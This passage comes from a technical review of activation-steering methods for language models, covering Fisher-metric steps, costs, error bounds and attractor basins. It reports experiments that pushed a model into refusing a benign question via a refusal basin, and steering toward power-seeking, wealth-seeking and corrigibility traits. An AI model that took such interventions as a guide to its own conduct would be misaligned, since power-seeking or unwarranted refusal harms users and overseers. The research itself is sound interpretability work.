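Most of the reduction in computation comes from calculating J once, at the starting activation, and reusing it for all 30 steps while updating H and q. The low-rank method reduces the computation for a single metric by a factor of about ten, and reusing J reduces it for the whole run by another factor of 26. Reusing J ignores any change in how the later layers respond as the activation moves.

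Wang and colleagues report that recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much compute and was less accurate, because the noise from re-estimating J outweighed the benefit. This result reflects the noise in their estimator, so J may still change a good deal along the path. They could have tested this on GPT-2 Small, where they computed J exactly, but their appendix on the approximation has no such test.

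The other checks in that appendix are also thin. Wang and colleagues say that the eigenvalues are stable when they change the number of tokens, but give no figures. They note that the finite-difference estimate is reproducible to machine precision, but this doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because repeating the calculation also repeats its rounding error. That error grows as ε shrinks, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal vectors. They also prove that a small enough error in the metric causes only a small error in the direction. The proof requires the metric error to be below the smallest eigenvalue of the damped metric, but the appendix doesn't estimate that error for either large model.

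The experiments took 31.4 GPU-hours for 600 cases on GPT-2 Small (3.1 minutes per case), 10.8 for 450 on Llama-3-8B (1.4 minutes) and 30.8 for 900 on Qwen3-8B (2.1 minutes). Each case took longer with the exact calculation on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, than with the approximate one on the other two models, which are about 65 times as large. The totals seem to include the competing methods and the calibration of step sizes, so a single steering run should take less time.

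### The cost of a full path

Computing a geodesic requires the metric at many points. Oozeer and colleagues divided each path into 50 segments and recomputed a Jacobian for every segment in every iteration of the solver. Using the exact metric was feasible in the weekdays experiment because they tracked only eight output probabilities and steered at layer 28 of 32. Each Jacobian therefore had eight rows and took eight backward passes, and each pass covered only about three layers.

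One iteration therefore takes 400 short backward passes, which is about as much computation as 40 passes through the whole network. An iteration at layer 2 would take about ten times as much. Ages have 92 outcomes, including "other", so an iteration for them would take 4,600 short passes even at layer 28.

The solver could avoid computing the full Jacobians. To compute the length of a segment Δ and its gradient with the metric held fixed, it needs only JΔ and one backward product. Each iteration then takes about 100 passes, however many outcomes there are. The discretised energy used for image generators takes about the same number, with one forward and one backward pass per point. A short list of answers therefore isn't necessary to make geodesics practical to compute, though 200 iterations would still take 20,000 passes for one path.

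The learned encoder replaces the last three layers and output layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which have roughly 1.2 billion weights, with a network of about 2.3 million. Running time falls by a smaller factor, because GPUs handle very small networks inefficiently. The encoder also has to be trained first, on about 1,000 activations per task. Oozeer and colleagues aimed to finish each task within 12 hours on one A100 GPU. An encoder is more worthwhile when there are many paths to compute, as with the 4,095 pairs of 91 ages compared with the 21 pairs of seven weekdays.

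Training can also replace the path search itself. Oozeer and colleagues describe a network that takes two endpoints and returns the whole curve:

c(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁ + [1 − (2t − 1)⁴] × N(φ(h₀), φ(h₁), t),

where φ is the encoder and N is a small network. The bracket is zero at both ends, so the curve always meets its endpoints. After training, each new path takes one pass through N. In preliminary runs, however, the curves ballooned far away from the straight line, so the reported results all use the slower solver. Training such a network on the exact metric would mean running the language model at every training step, which they consider too expensive.

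Graph search is another option. We could record the model's outputs for 1,000 ordinary activations, link each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, and give each link the Hellinger distance between its two outputs. This takes 1,000 forward passes and no derivatives, and a standard shortest-path algorithm then finds a route between any two activations almost instantly. Every point on the route would be an activation the model has produced. However, the links don't measure the outputs between their endpoints, and for weekdays the activations form seven clusters with few activations between them.

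### Steering a 500-token reply

Suppose we steer Llama-3-8B at its middle layer and compute a new correction for every token. The table counts a backward pass as the same amount of compute as a forward pass and leaves out smaller computations.

| Method | Passes through the upper half, per token | Arithmetic relative to an unsteered reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 0 | 1 |
| One corrected step, 85 iterations | 170 | 86 |
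| FishBack's approximation, 30 steps | 480 | 241 |
| 30 corrected steps, 85 iterations each | 5,100 | 2,551 |
| 30 steps, filling in J each time | 122,880 | 61,441 |

If an unsteered reply takes ten seconds and time grows in proportion to the amount of arithmetic, the same reply takes 14 minutes with a single corrected step per token, 40 minutes with FishBack's approximation, and a week with all of J computed at every step.

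The real slowdown should be smaller for FishBack. When a GPU generates one token at a time, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, so it can process many vectors together in little more time than one. FishBack's 70 random vectors can go through as one batch, and the 70 basis vectors as another. Conjugate gradient iterations can't be batched because each starts from the result of the last. FishBack's approximation may therefore be faster than conjugate gradients, even though it needs more passes.

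### What can be computed once

The 50 eigenvectors for a context take up less than a megabyte and don't depend on the concept, so we can reuse them to steer the same activation toward a different concept. We only need to compute a new q, which takes one backward pass, whereas with conjugate gradients we would have to start the solve again.

Entesari and colleagues reuse the metric across a whole search. They steer at the last layer, where the method needs no Jacobian, and estimate H at each token position from the first batch of responses. They never form these matrices in full, since storing one for each of 512 positions at a width of 4,096 would take 34 GB. Updating the estimate during the search brought no visible benefit in a single-seed comparison, where the frozen estimate gave an average reward of 9.26 and two updated versions gave 9.06 and 8.92.

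They also timed the search on one H200 GPU, with 256 responses of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. The table includes AISP, which also searches for vectors to add at the last layer, but without the Fisher penalty.

| Method | 1.2B model: time, peak memory | 4B model: time, peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 256 responses and keep the best | 24 s, 3.7 GB | 79 s, 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43 s, 3.5 GB | 196 s, 10.5 GB |
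| Fisher penalty | 49 s, 10.7 GB | 167 s, 38.8 GB |

The method with the Fisher penalty takes about twice as long as plain sampling. AISP is similarly slow, so most of the extra time probably comes from alternating between generation and updates. The penalty mainly increases memory use, which Entesari and colleagues attribute partly to stored activations and to intermediate results with one entry per vocabulary token.

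Calculating a corrected update in advance and adding it to every prompt takes the least computation at run time. Picozzi averages the gradient over four example prompts and the metric over four reference prompts, and the resulting updates carried over to new prompts. Each product with the averaged metric takes four times as much computation as with one prompt. Picozzi sets the damping here to 3% of the largest eigenvalue, and the same formula then gives at most 48 iterations, or about 400 passes per step.

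After that, the update takes the same compute as adding a CAA vector, which is 4,096 additions per token, compared with about 8 billion multiplications for the model itself. The tradeoff is that the correction fits the average of the reference prompts and does not use the metric at the activation it changes.

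## How far from the starting activation can the metric be trusted?

The pullback Fisher metric is exact only in the limit of small moves. For longer moves, it can underestimate the change in output by a factor of 30, especially when the model initially gives one next token nearly all the probability. The direction of the corrected step is more reliable than the predicted amount of change.

### Turning a "yes" into a "no"

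Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and its activation is a single number h, the log-odds of "yes". Then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) and G = p(1 − p).

"Yes" has a probability of 99.75% at h = 6, and "no" has the same probability at h = −6. For the move from 6 to −6, the metric at the start, G = 0.00247, gives an estimated length of 12 × √0.00247 = 0.60 and an estimated KL divergence of ½ × 0.00247 × 12² = 0.18 nats. The true Fisher–Rao length is 2.94 and the true KL divergence is 5.97 nats.

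G is small at h = 6 because the model is nearly certain there. At h = 0, where the answer flips, G is about a hundred times as large. When the model starts out undecided, the metric at the start overestimates the change instead. For a move from h = 0 to h = 6, it predicts a length of 3.00 and a KL divergence of 4.50 nats, but the true values are 1.47 and 2.31.

Measuring G again along the way corrects the predicted length. The table shows the result of splitting the move from 6 to −6 into equal steps, measuring G at the start of each step, and adding up the predicted lengths.

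| Number of steps | Total length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 2.92 |
| 12 | 2.94 |

KL divergences don't add up in this way: the predicted divergences of the twelve steps total only 0.50 nats. To recover the divergence between the first output and the last, we have to weight each measurement by the share of the path that is still to come:

KL = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δ² G(h + tδ) dt,

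where δ is the whole move, here −12. The same twelve measurements then give 5.98 nats. In practice it is easier to run the model at the final activation and compute the divergence directly. That takes one pass, but it doesn't tell us which other move would have changed the output less.

### How quickly the error grows

Picozzi derives the next term in the expansion of the KL divergence:

KL ≈ ½ Var(a) + ⅙ [M₃(a) + 3 Cov(a, b)].

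Here a lists the first-order changes in the logits, b lists their second derivatives along the move, and M₃ is the third central moment. The variance, covariance and third moment all weight tokens by their current probabilities. Var(a) is δᵀGδ. M₃ comes from the softmax, and Cov(a, b) from the curvature of the layers between the activation and the output.

In the yes/no example, b is zero. Moving by 0.1 from h = 6 towards 0 changes the output about 3% more than the metric predicts, and moving by 1 changes it 43% more. Moving by 1 from h = 0 changes it 4% less than predicted.

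In real networks the curvature of the layers matters too. Picozzi estimated the third-order term directly in Pythia-410M, at three depths for four prompts. The softmax part alone differed from this estimate by 0.345 on average, and adding the layers' part cut the error to 0.018. This is a small test, but it suggests that FishBack may miss a large part of the change in the metric by reusing J for all 30 steps.

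Comparisons between two steps are less sensitive to distance, because some of the error affects both. Picozzi predicted how much more a flat step would change the output than a corrected one. At intervention sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 on Picozzi's relative scale, the corrected step's measured advantage averaged 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 times the prediction. This ratio fell with each increase in size in all 11 models. A predicted tenfold advantage would therefore still be about 7.6-fold at the largest size. These ratios don't measure how accurately the metric predicts the KL divergence of either step on its own.

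### A critical radius that is easy to exceed

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error in terms of step length. Suppose that near the starting activation the error in the predicted KL divergence is at most C‖δ‖³, and that m is the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions in which they solve for the step. The error is then at most a fraction η of the predicted divergence whenever

‖δ‖ ≤ ηm / (2C).

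They call this limit the critical radius. The error in the predicted gain in the score sets a similar limit, and the smaller of the two applies. In the yes/no example, allowing a 10% error in the KL divergence gives a radius of about 0.24, a fiftieth of the distance from 6 to −6.

The radius is a worst case because it uses the smallest eigenvalue regardless of the step's direction. When the metric's eigenvalues differ widely, the radius can be tiny even if the formula works well over long distances in some directions.

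Wang and colleagues also tested steps beyond the critical radius, on artificial softmax models small enough for them to find the true least disruptive direction. The typical step was 82 to 1,183 times as long as the radius, depending on the model's size. The corrected direction was still almost the same as the least disruptive one, with median cosines of 0.997 to 1.000, and the flat step changed the output 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as the corrected step.

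The test supports using the direction at distances where the bound guarantees nothing. However, the test changed the score by only 0.1, and the artificial models may lack the sharp transitions of a trained network. When we raised the score by 1 in the three-token example, a single corrected step changed the output 7% more than necessary.

The corrected step may also go too far in some directions, because it divides by G and so moves furthest where G is smallest. If two independent directions raise the score equally fast, but G is 0.0025 along one and 0.25 along the other, the step goes a hundred times as far along the first. A small G can mean that a direction is harmless, or that one answer has nearly all the probability at the start but another will overtake it further along. The metric at the starting activation can't show which is true. For directions with zero length under G, Wang and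 colleagues note that the formula guarantees nothing beyond second order, and their solution excludes these directions.

Checking the actual output is a simple safeguard. Picozzi limits each step of a multi-step path to a measured change of 0.02 nats. In the yes/no example, the metric at h = 6 suggests that a step of 4.0 would stay within this limit, but it actually changes the output by 0.12 nats. The longest step that stays within the limit is about 2.5.

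### Attracting basins

In the yes/no example, the softmax function alone creates the flat regions and the steep slope between them. The layers of a language model can also create them by damping small changes to an activation and amplifying larger ones.

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described networks that settle into one of several stored states. The starting points that lead to the same state form that state's basin of attraction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* looks for similar basins in language models, building on several earlier studies. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported plateaus in GPT-2's response to altered activations, and Janiak and colleagues described "stable regions". In 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the damping of changes to activations mainly to the feedforward layers, which process each token separately.

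The new study probes Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by moving an activation x around a circle:

x(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is the direction of x and u is a perpendicular direction of length one. The circle keeps the activation's length fixed. The researchers pass every point through a few layers, such as 16 to 19, and measure how fast the result moves as θ changes. Low speed means that the layers draw neighbouring points together, and high speed means that they spread them apart.

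The square of this speed is ẋᵀJᵀJẋ, where ẋ is the velocity along the circle and J is now the Jacobian of the chosen layers. The speed is therefore the length of ẋ under the metric JᵀJ from the work on image generators, except that the output is a later activation instead of an image. The probes show how this metric varies across activation space, but not how the Fisher metric varies.

The speed was low around natural activations, meaning those that the models produce from ordinary text, and peaked at about 90° on either side. On a circle through two natural activations, each typically had its own region of low speed, with a barrier of high speed between them. Pairs of synthetic activations, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, usually shared one region without a barrier. Depending on the model, a random natural pair had a higher barrier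 than a random Gaussian pair with a probability of 0.94 to 0.98.

Some of these experiments removed all the preceding text except the start-of-sequence token, to isolate the effect of the feedforward layers. Attention to a real context could change the barriers, but a related pattern in how the layers change an activation's length looked similar when the context was kept.

### Steering into a basin

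If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, a fixed strength will overshoot for some tokens and fall short for others. The researchers tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their steering vector was the difference between the average layer-16 activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. For each token, their adaptive method chooses the strength that moves the activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the method applies no steering, on the assumption that the model is already producing Chinese.

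They compared this method with two fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese and how often it was in another language. The rest were punctuation and other neutral tokens.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other language | FineWeb: Chinese | FineWeb: other language |
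|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference between averages | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One strength tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement over the first row comes from ordinary tuning. The adaptive method adds one percentage point of Chinese tokens on Wikipedia and three on FineWeb. The larger gain on FineWeb suggests that basins help most when the text differs from that used for tuning. On Wikipedia, the method falls ten points short of the result with the best possible strengths, so the bottom of the basin is often not the best place to stop.

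In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers found a similar pair of basins, one for complying with a request and one for refusing it. When they moved only the activation of the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to fall in that basin too. A change at one position can therefore affect the rest of the reply, while G describes only the next-token distribution.

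### What the metric measures at the bottom of a basin

At the bottom of a basin, the later layers shrink small changes, so J is small and G tends to be small too. The metric then underestimates the effect of leaving the basin, as it did at h = 6. If we take equal short steps along a straight line, we expect their lengths under the Fisher metric to increase towards the barrier and decrease beyond it.

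The gradient of the score shrinks too, because it also passes through J. This may explain why the corrected direction stays reliable farther from the start than the predicted amount of change does. Suppose the later layers shrink every direction by the same factor s. The metric becomes s²G and the gradient becomes sq, so the solved step is G⁻¹q/s, which has the same direction as before. The predicted ratio between flat and corrected steps doesn't change either. Real basins may shrink some directions more than others, and then the best direction at the bottom can differ from the best one at the barrier.

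Remeasuring the metric along the path lets a method adapt as it approaches a barrier, but the method also needs a stopping rule. FishBack stops when the concept probability reaches a target between 0.3 and 0.9. In the yes/no example, a target of 0.5 means stopping at h = 0, where the output is most sensitive to small errors in the activation. The adaptive method would continue to the bottom of the next basin, where the result should be more stable, but it would not allow control over intermediate probabilities. Nobody has shown that two forms of the same verb lie in separate basins, so FishBack's targets may not fall on a barrier.

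### Does a small change in output keep activations natural?

Wurgaft and colleagues expect a path that passes through natural outputs to pass through natural activations too, because they think the structure of the concepts a model reasons about shapes both. Their experiments with weekdays and ages support this for paths that follow the usual outputs in order, within a few dozen chosen directions.

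Another argument in favour is that the full next-token distribution carries a lot of information. Picozzi cites earlier work showing that much of a prompt can be reconstructed from this distribution, and that different prompts almost always lead to different activations. A metric defined over the whole vocabulary therefore restricts a path much more than one defined over only the seven weekdays.

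But both results concern activations that come from real prompts. They don't rule out an artificial activation that gives nearly the same output. Moving a short way along a direction that has zero length under G produces such an activation, and damping at the bottom of a basin makes many more activations nearly equivalent.

The basin experiments are more direct evidence against relying on output change alone. Across a single layer, the speed around a Gaussian activation did not differ significantly from the speed around a natural one. A significant difference appeared only after several layers, on circles through two activations. If the Fisher metric behaves the same way, we can't tell from G at one activation whether the model would ever produce that activation.

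An unnatural activation may be harmless if later layers correct it. Natural activations grow moderately in length as they pass through the middle layers, while Gaussian ones often shrink at first. After more layers, their growth approaches the natural rate, which the researchers interpret as correction. This correction may protect the next-token prediction, but other tokens can attend to the altered activation before the correction is complete. Similar growth doesn't show that the model has recovered the right meaning.

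### Would a density term solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to count steps as longer where natural activations are rare, as the density metric of Wurgaft and colleagues does. In image generators, geodesics stayed near the data only after a similar addition to the metric. This remedy would also discourage long detours in directions that don't affect the output.

We have to add the density as a separate term, because if we only multiply G by a factor that grows in empty regions, directions of zero length still have zero length. Adding a second matrix fixes this, but we then have to choose its weight relative to G. If the second matrix is a multiple of the identity, the result again depends on the coordinates.

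Estimating the density is harder. Samples from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance could still be distinguished from natural activations by how much their length changed across one layer. At the layer where this test worked best, a random natural activation grew more than a random Gaussian one with a probability of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model.

In many dimensions, the points of highest density can also be far from typical activations. Suppose activations follow a standard Gaussian in 64 coordinates, the number that Wurgaft and colleagues kept. A typical activation lies about 8 units from the mean, but the density at the mean is about 80 trillion (e³²) times the density there. A path chosen for high density will therefore tend to pass near the mean, where there are almost no activations. Manifold steering avoids this by following its fitted curve.

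A density with a separate peak for each cluster would keep paths away from the centre, but a path between two clusters would still have to cross the gap between them. Gupta and colleagues found such gaps between days of the week at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A density term can favour a narrower crossing, but the path will still pass through activations that don't occur naturally.

An overall density also doesn't depend on the prompt. An activation from the middle of a Chinese article would be unnatural after an English sentence, but steering from English to Chinese deliberately puts it there. A density conditioned on the prompt would therefore penalise the intended change. The overall density ensures only that the activation would be normal in some context.

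## Does the method help with honesty, sycophancy and whole responses?

In small models, corrected steps made true or unflattering answers more likely while changing several times less elsewhere than flat steps did. Picozzi tested these steps on answers written in advance, so the results don't show that the models' own answers became more honest. Entesari and colleagues steered whole responses using a Fisher penalty and found answers that scored higher on a reward model, but the steering still changed the output distribution a great deal.

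### From one word to a whole reply

A verb ending shows up in the next token, and we can list the tokens that carry it. We can't make such a list for honesty, because a sentence like "Your essay is excellent" can be honest or flattering depending on the essay. In the weekday tasks, the average activation for Friday could serve as an endpoint. Honesty has no single endpoint, because a long reply has a new activation at every token and many different replies are equally honest.

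The effects of steering also build up, because the model reads its own output. The KL divergence between whole replies is a sum over tokens:

KL(reply) = Σ_t average KL at token t,

where each average runs over the text that might come before token t. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. A typical steered reply is then about 150 times as likely under steering as without it (e⁵ ≈ 148).

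The pullback metric extends to whole replies. If we alter one activation at the end of the prompt by a small δ, the divergence is about ½δᵀG_replyδ, with

G_reply = Σ_t average of J_tᵀH_tJ_t.

J_t describes how the altered activation affects the last layer at token t of the reply, and H_t is the last layer's metric at that token. The term for t = 1 is the next-token metric G. Including the other terms requires sampling replies and computing every matrix product through all their tokens.

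### Scoring a trait with two prepared answers

Picozzi steered toward truthfulness, away from sycophancy, and toward a positive writing style, and scored all three in the same way. Each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. The score is the log-odds between them:

score = Σ_t ln p(preferred token t) − Σ_t ln p(rejected token t),

where the probability of each token depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens of the same answer. The truthfulness pairs contrasted true and false capital cities, and the sycophancy pairs contrasted honest and flattering replies.

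This score covers answers of any length and has a gradient, so the corrected step needs no list of tokens. It also needs no text from the steered model. If the preferred answer's probability rises from one in a million to two in a million while the rejected answer's stays at one in a million, the score rises by 0.69, but the model still almost always writes something else.

Questions about capital cities are also a narrow test of honesty. A model can rank Canberra above Sydney as the capital of Australia and still agree with a user's mistake or fail to express its uncertainty.

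### Updates learned on four prompts

Most of the corrected steps described so far were computed for one prompt at a time. Picozzi tested a reusable update, which is closer to how people use steering vectors, for two traits, truth preference and anti-sycophancy. The models were BLOOM-560M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2-1.5B. For each trait, Picozzi computed the update from four example prompts and applied it unchanged to eight new ones, at the last token of the prompt and about 45% of the way through the network.

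The experiment compared three directions. The first, the flat step, was the average gradient over the four example prompts. The second corrected this gradient with the metric averaged over the same prompts. The third instead used the metric averaged over four separate reference prompts, chosen to represent text that steering should not affect. Picozzi scaled all three to raise the average score on the example prompts by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 nats.

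The side effect of each update was the KL divergence summed over every token of a fixed continuation of each reference prompt. The flat update produced 2.9 to 6.3 times as much divergence as the update corrected on the reference prompts, and the update corrected on the example prompts produced at least 2.1 times as much. So an update changes the model's outputs on a set of prompts least when the metric comes from those prompts.

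The average score rose on the new prompts in all 24 combinations of model, trait and size of change, but the increases were small. The largest target on the example prompts was 0.2 nats, which would raise the probability of one of two equally likely answers from 50% to 55%. The smallest average increase on the new prompts was 0.013 nats, which would raise it to 50.3%.

Three features of the design make the reduction in side effects hard to generalise. The reference prompts that supplied the metric also supplied the text for measuring side effects, so the ratio is weak evidence about unrelated text. Picozzi matched the strength of the updates on the example prompts but not on the new ones, where an update with smaller side effects might also have had a weaker intended effect. And because the continuations were fixed, the measurement leaves out any change in what the model would have written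 itself.

The measured side effects do include changes to later tokens, though, while the metric was computed only at the end of each reference prompt. This is some evidence that limiting changes to the next token also limits changes to the ones after it. A breakdown by token would make the evidence stronger, since the sum includes the first token, which the metric covers directly.

The method can also combine traits by adding their gradients before solving for the step. Picozzi targeted an increase of 0.05 nats in both truth preference and anti-sycophancy. Both scores rose on the new prompts in all four models, with smaller side effects on the reference text than the equivalent flat update had.

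### Steering chat models

The largest ratios come from two models trained to follow instructions, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. For these models, Picozzi computed a separate direction for each of 12 prompts, applied it at several strengths, and compared the methods where they changed the score by the same average amount. The flat step caused 8 to 74 times as much off-target KL divergence as the corrected step for sycophancy, 30 to 190 times as much for truthfulness, and 4 to 550 times as much for style.

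A 20-question test found no difference between the two steps in these experiments. The ranges are also hard to interpret because Picozzi describes the measurement for sycophancy and truthfulness in two ways. In one passage, he describes off-target change on the steered prompts, but in a figure caption he describes it on unrelated, neutral prompts.

Picozzi also reports that CAA often failed to reach the required change. But Picozzi's version of CAA averages gradients over the contrasting answers, whereas ordinary CAA averages differences between activations, so this failure is weak evidence about the steering vectors that most people use. The same is true of a test that combined two traits, where adding this baseline's vectors for sycophancy and style moved sycophancy in the wrong direction.

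### Splitting the change in a whole response

Entesari and colleagues deal with whole responses directly. Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), searches for a separate set of vectors for each prompt, one vector per token position, and adds them after the last layer. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample K responses from the steered model and score each with the reward function.
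2. Compare each response's reward with the average reward of the others.
3. Change the vectors so that the tokens of better-than-average responses become more likely, and those of worse-than-average responses less likely.
4. Pull each vector u_t back by an amount proportional to F_tu_t, where F_t is the last layer's metric at position t, averaged over unsteered responses.

After N rounds, MISVO returns the best response found. The vector for position 40 is the same whatever the model has written by then, so it can apply to different words in different responses.

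Because the vectors enter after the last layer, u_t directly affects only the distribution of token t. It affects later tokens through the text, when the model picks a different token and continues from there. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of the whole response's KL divergence splits into two parts accordingly:

∇KL = average of F_t(u_t)u_t + average of s_tℓ_{>t}.

The first part is the direct effect on token t, where the metric F_t(u_t) is measured at the steered activation. In the second part, s_t is the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen token, and ℓ_{>t} is the log of the ratio between the probability of the rest of the response with steering and its probability without steering.

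Suppose the first word of an answer is "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and the later vectors change the rest of the answer by 0.5 nats after "Yes" and 0.1 nats after "No". Steering the first word to 60% "Yes" adds 0.020 nats directly. It also adds 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.040 nats indirectly, because the model says "Yes" more often and the later vectors change the answer more after "Yes". If we halve every vector, the direct part falls to about a quarter and the indirect part to about an eighth, so each is about 0.005 nats. With still smaller vectors, the direct part dominates.

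MISVO leaves out the later-token part, which is hard to estimate from a few samples, and uses the fixed metric from unsteered responses in the direct part. The error in the gradient is at most

3B³‖u_t‖² + √V B³‖u_t‖ Σ_{s<t}‖u_s‖ + B³ Σ_{s>t}‖u_s‖²,

where V is the vocabulary size and B is the largest factor by which the unembedding matrix can stretch a vector. The terms account for the change in the metric as u_t grows, for differences in the preceding text, and for the omitted later-token part. Every term contains a product of two vector lengths, while the penalty's own gradient contains only one. This is why the two gradients agree for small vectors.

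The guarantee covers only extremely small vectors. Suppose all 512 positions have vectors of length s and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Halfway through the response, the error bound is then smaller than the largest possible direct gradient, B²s, only if Bs is below about 1/80,000. In one experiment, the vectors had a total length of 340, or about 15 per position if they were equally long. Entesari and colleagues note that their result does not guarantee accuracy for large interventions.

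The later-token part would vanish if we measured the divergence from the unsteered model to the steered one, because we would then average over unsteered text, which doesn't depend on the vectors. The two directions agree to second order but can differ a lot when steering is this strong.

### Rewards for preferences and code

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and on 120 programming problems. A small reward model scored the responses to the preference prompts, and the reward for the programming problems was the share of unit tests passed. The main baseline, Best-of-N, samples N responses without steering and keeps the one with the highest reward. Every method could sample 256 responses per prompt on the two smallest models and 1,024 on the others. The table gives averages over three runs. For AISP on the code tasks, it gives the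 results from the better of its two settings.

| Model | Preference reward: Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO | Code tests passed: Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

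MISVO beat Best-of-N on preferences for all four models, though AISP did better than MISVO on Llama 3. The gains on code are less certain. MISVO tied with Best-of-N on Llama 3, and its 2.2-point lead on Gemma 3 amounts to fewer than three problems and is about the size of the standard deviation between runs.

The search seems to improve the steered model itself, not just find a high-scoring response by chance. On LFM2.5, the average reward of the sampled responses rose from round to round, whereas AISP's average fell in later rounds. But the reward model that guided the search also scored the result, so some of the gain may come from responses that it overrates. Entesari and colleagues also measured repetition and how closely a response's topic matched the prompt. Both stayed close to Best-of-N, but neither measure would detect a false statement.

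For code, the same tests guided the search and determined the final score, so the results apply to users who already have tests and want a program that passes them.

In the smaller experiment on penalties, the Fisher penalty reached a reward of 9.60 at a divergence of 47.5 nats, while Best-of-N reached 8.89. Choosing the best of 256 samples can make a response at most 256 times as likely as in a single draw, so Best-of-N changes the distribution of responses by at most ln 256, or 5.5 nats. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because Entesari and colleagues measured the 47.5 nats on text from the unsteered model. Still, MISVO seems to have changed the distribution much more than Best-of-N did to get its extra reward.

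The plain Euclidean penalty reached a reward of 8.39, which was worse than Best-of-N. But it limited the vectors to about a seventh of their length under the Fisher penalty, so a weaker Euclidean penalty might have done better.

Another variant penalised the KL divergence itself instead of the Fisher approximation. It achieved a lower reward (8.49) and a higher divergence (120.1 nats) than the Fisher penalty. Noise may be the reason, because this variant has to estimate the later-token part from samples, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause. The result suggests that an approximate penalty with an exact gradient can work better in practice than the exact penalty with a noisy gradient.

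### Curved steering without an output metric

Other methods also steer along curves, but derive them from the activations. *Curveball Steering* is the most relevant for traits because its tests include free text. It is based on kernel PCA, which finds the main directions of variation after adding products of the entries as extra coordinates. For example, an activation with entries a and b also gets coordinates for a², ab and b². A straight move in this larger space generally corresponds to a curve in the original one.

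The method computes kernel PCA coordinates for example activations with and without the behaviour, and takes the direction between the two averages. At each new token, it adds a multiple of this direction to the current activation's coordinates and converts the result back into an activation. The conversion is approximate, so the method adds back the part of the original activation that the coordinates could not represent. The size and direction of the change depend on the starting activation, unlike those of a fixed vector.

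To justify steering along a curved path, the paper trains several VAEs on activations and computes geodesics in their latent spaces. It uses the metric from *Latent Space Oddity*, which combines changes in the decoder's mean and spread. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, it divides the geodesic's length by the straight-line distance in the latent space. The ratios often differ from 1 and vary by concept, which the paper presents as evidence that activation space isn't flat.

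That conclusion needs more support. If the decoder doubles every latent distance, all the ratios are 2, even though the metric is constant and every geodesic is straight. A better test would divide the geodesic's length by the length of the straight latent line under the same metric. The metric also measures changes in reconstructed activations rather than in the language model's output, and the steering method doesn't use this metric.

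The main tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For the first four behaviours in the table, the figures are the largest increase in the probability of choosing the matching option in a two-choice question. For the others, they are the increase in a judge model's score, out of 100, for free text.

| Behaviour | Curveball on Llama | Linear on Llama | Curveball on Phi | Linear on Phi |
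|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball had the larger effect in seven of the eight two-choice comparisons. In free text it had the larger effect in three, the smaller in four and tied in one, and on Llama its effect was much smaller for humour and rudeness. The two formats tested different behaviours, so the format may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about Picozzi's results too, since a method that does well on prepared answers may not do well when the model writes its own.

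Linear steering's results on Phi are also odd, because it hardly changed any of the two-choice answers but raised the free-text scores by 61 to 90 points. This suggests a problem with the steering strengths or examples used for the two-choice questions, which would exaggerate Curveball's lead on them. The comparison also doesn't match the methods on side effects, so a larger effect may have come with more damage.

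*Curveball Steering* also reports a test on artificial activations placed on spheres of adjustable curvature in 512 dimensions. Linear steering and Curveball did about equally well when curvature was low. When it was high, linear steering pushed points far from the sphere, while Curveball kept them much closer to it. This supports using curved paths where the data are curved, but it doesn't help us choose between a curve based on activations and one based on outputs. Neither do results from methods that rotate activations along a great circle.

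### Prompting, fine-tuning and editing

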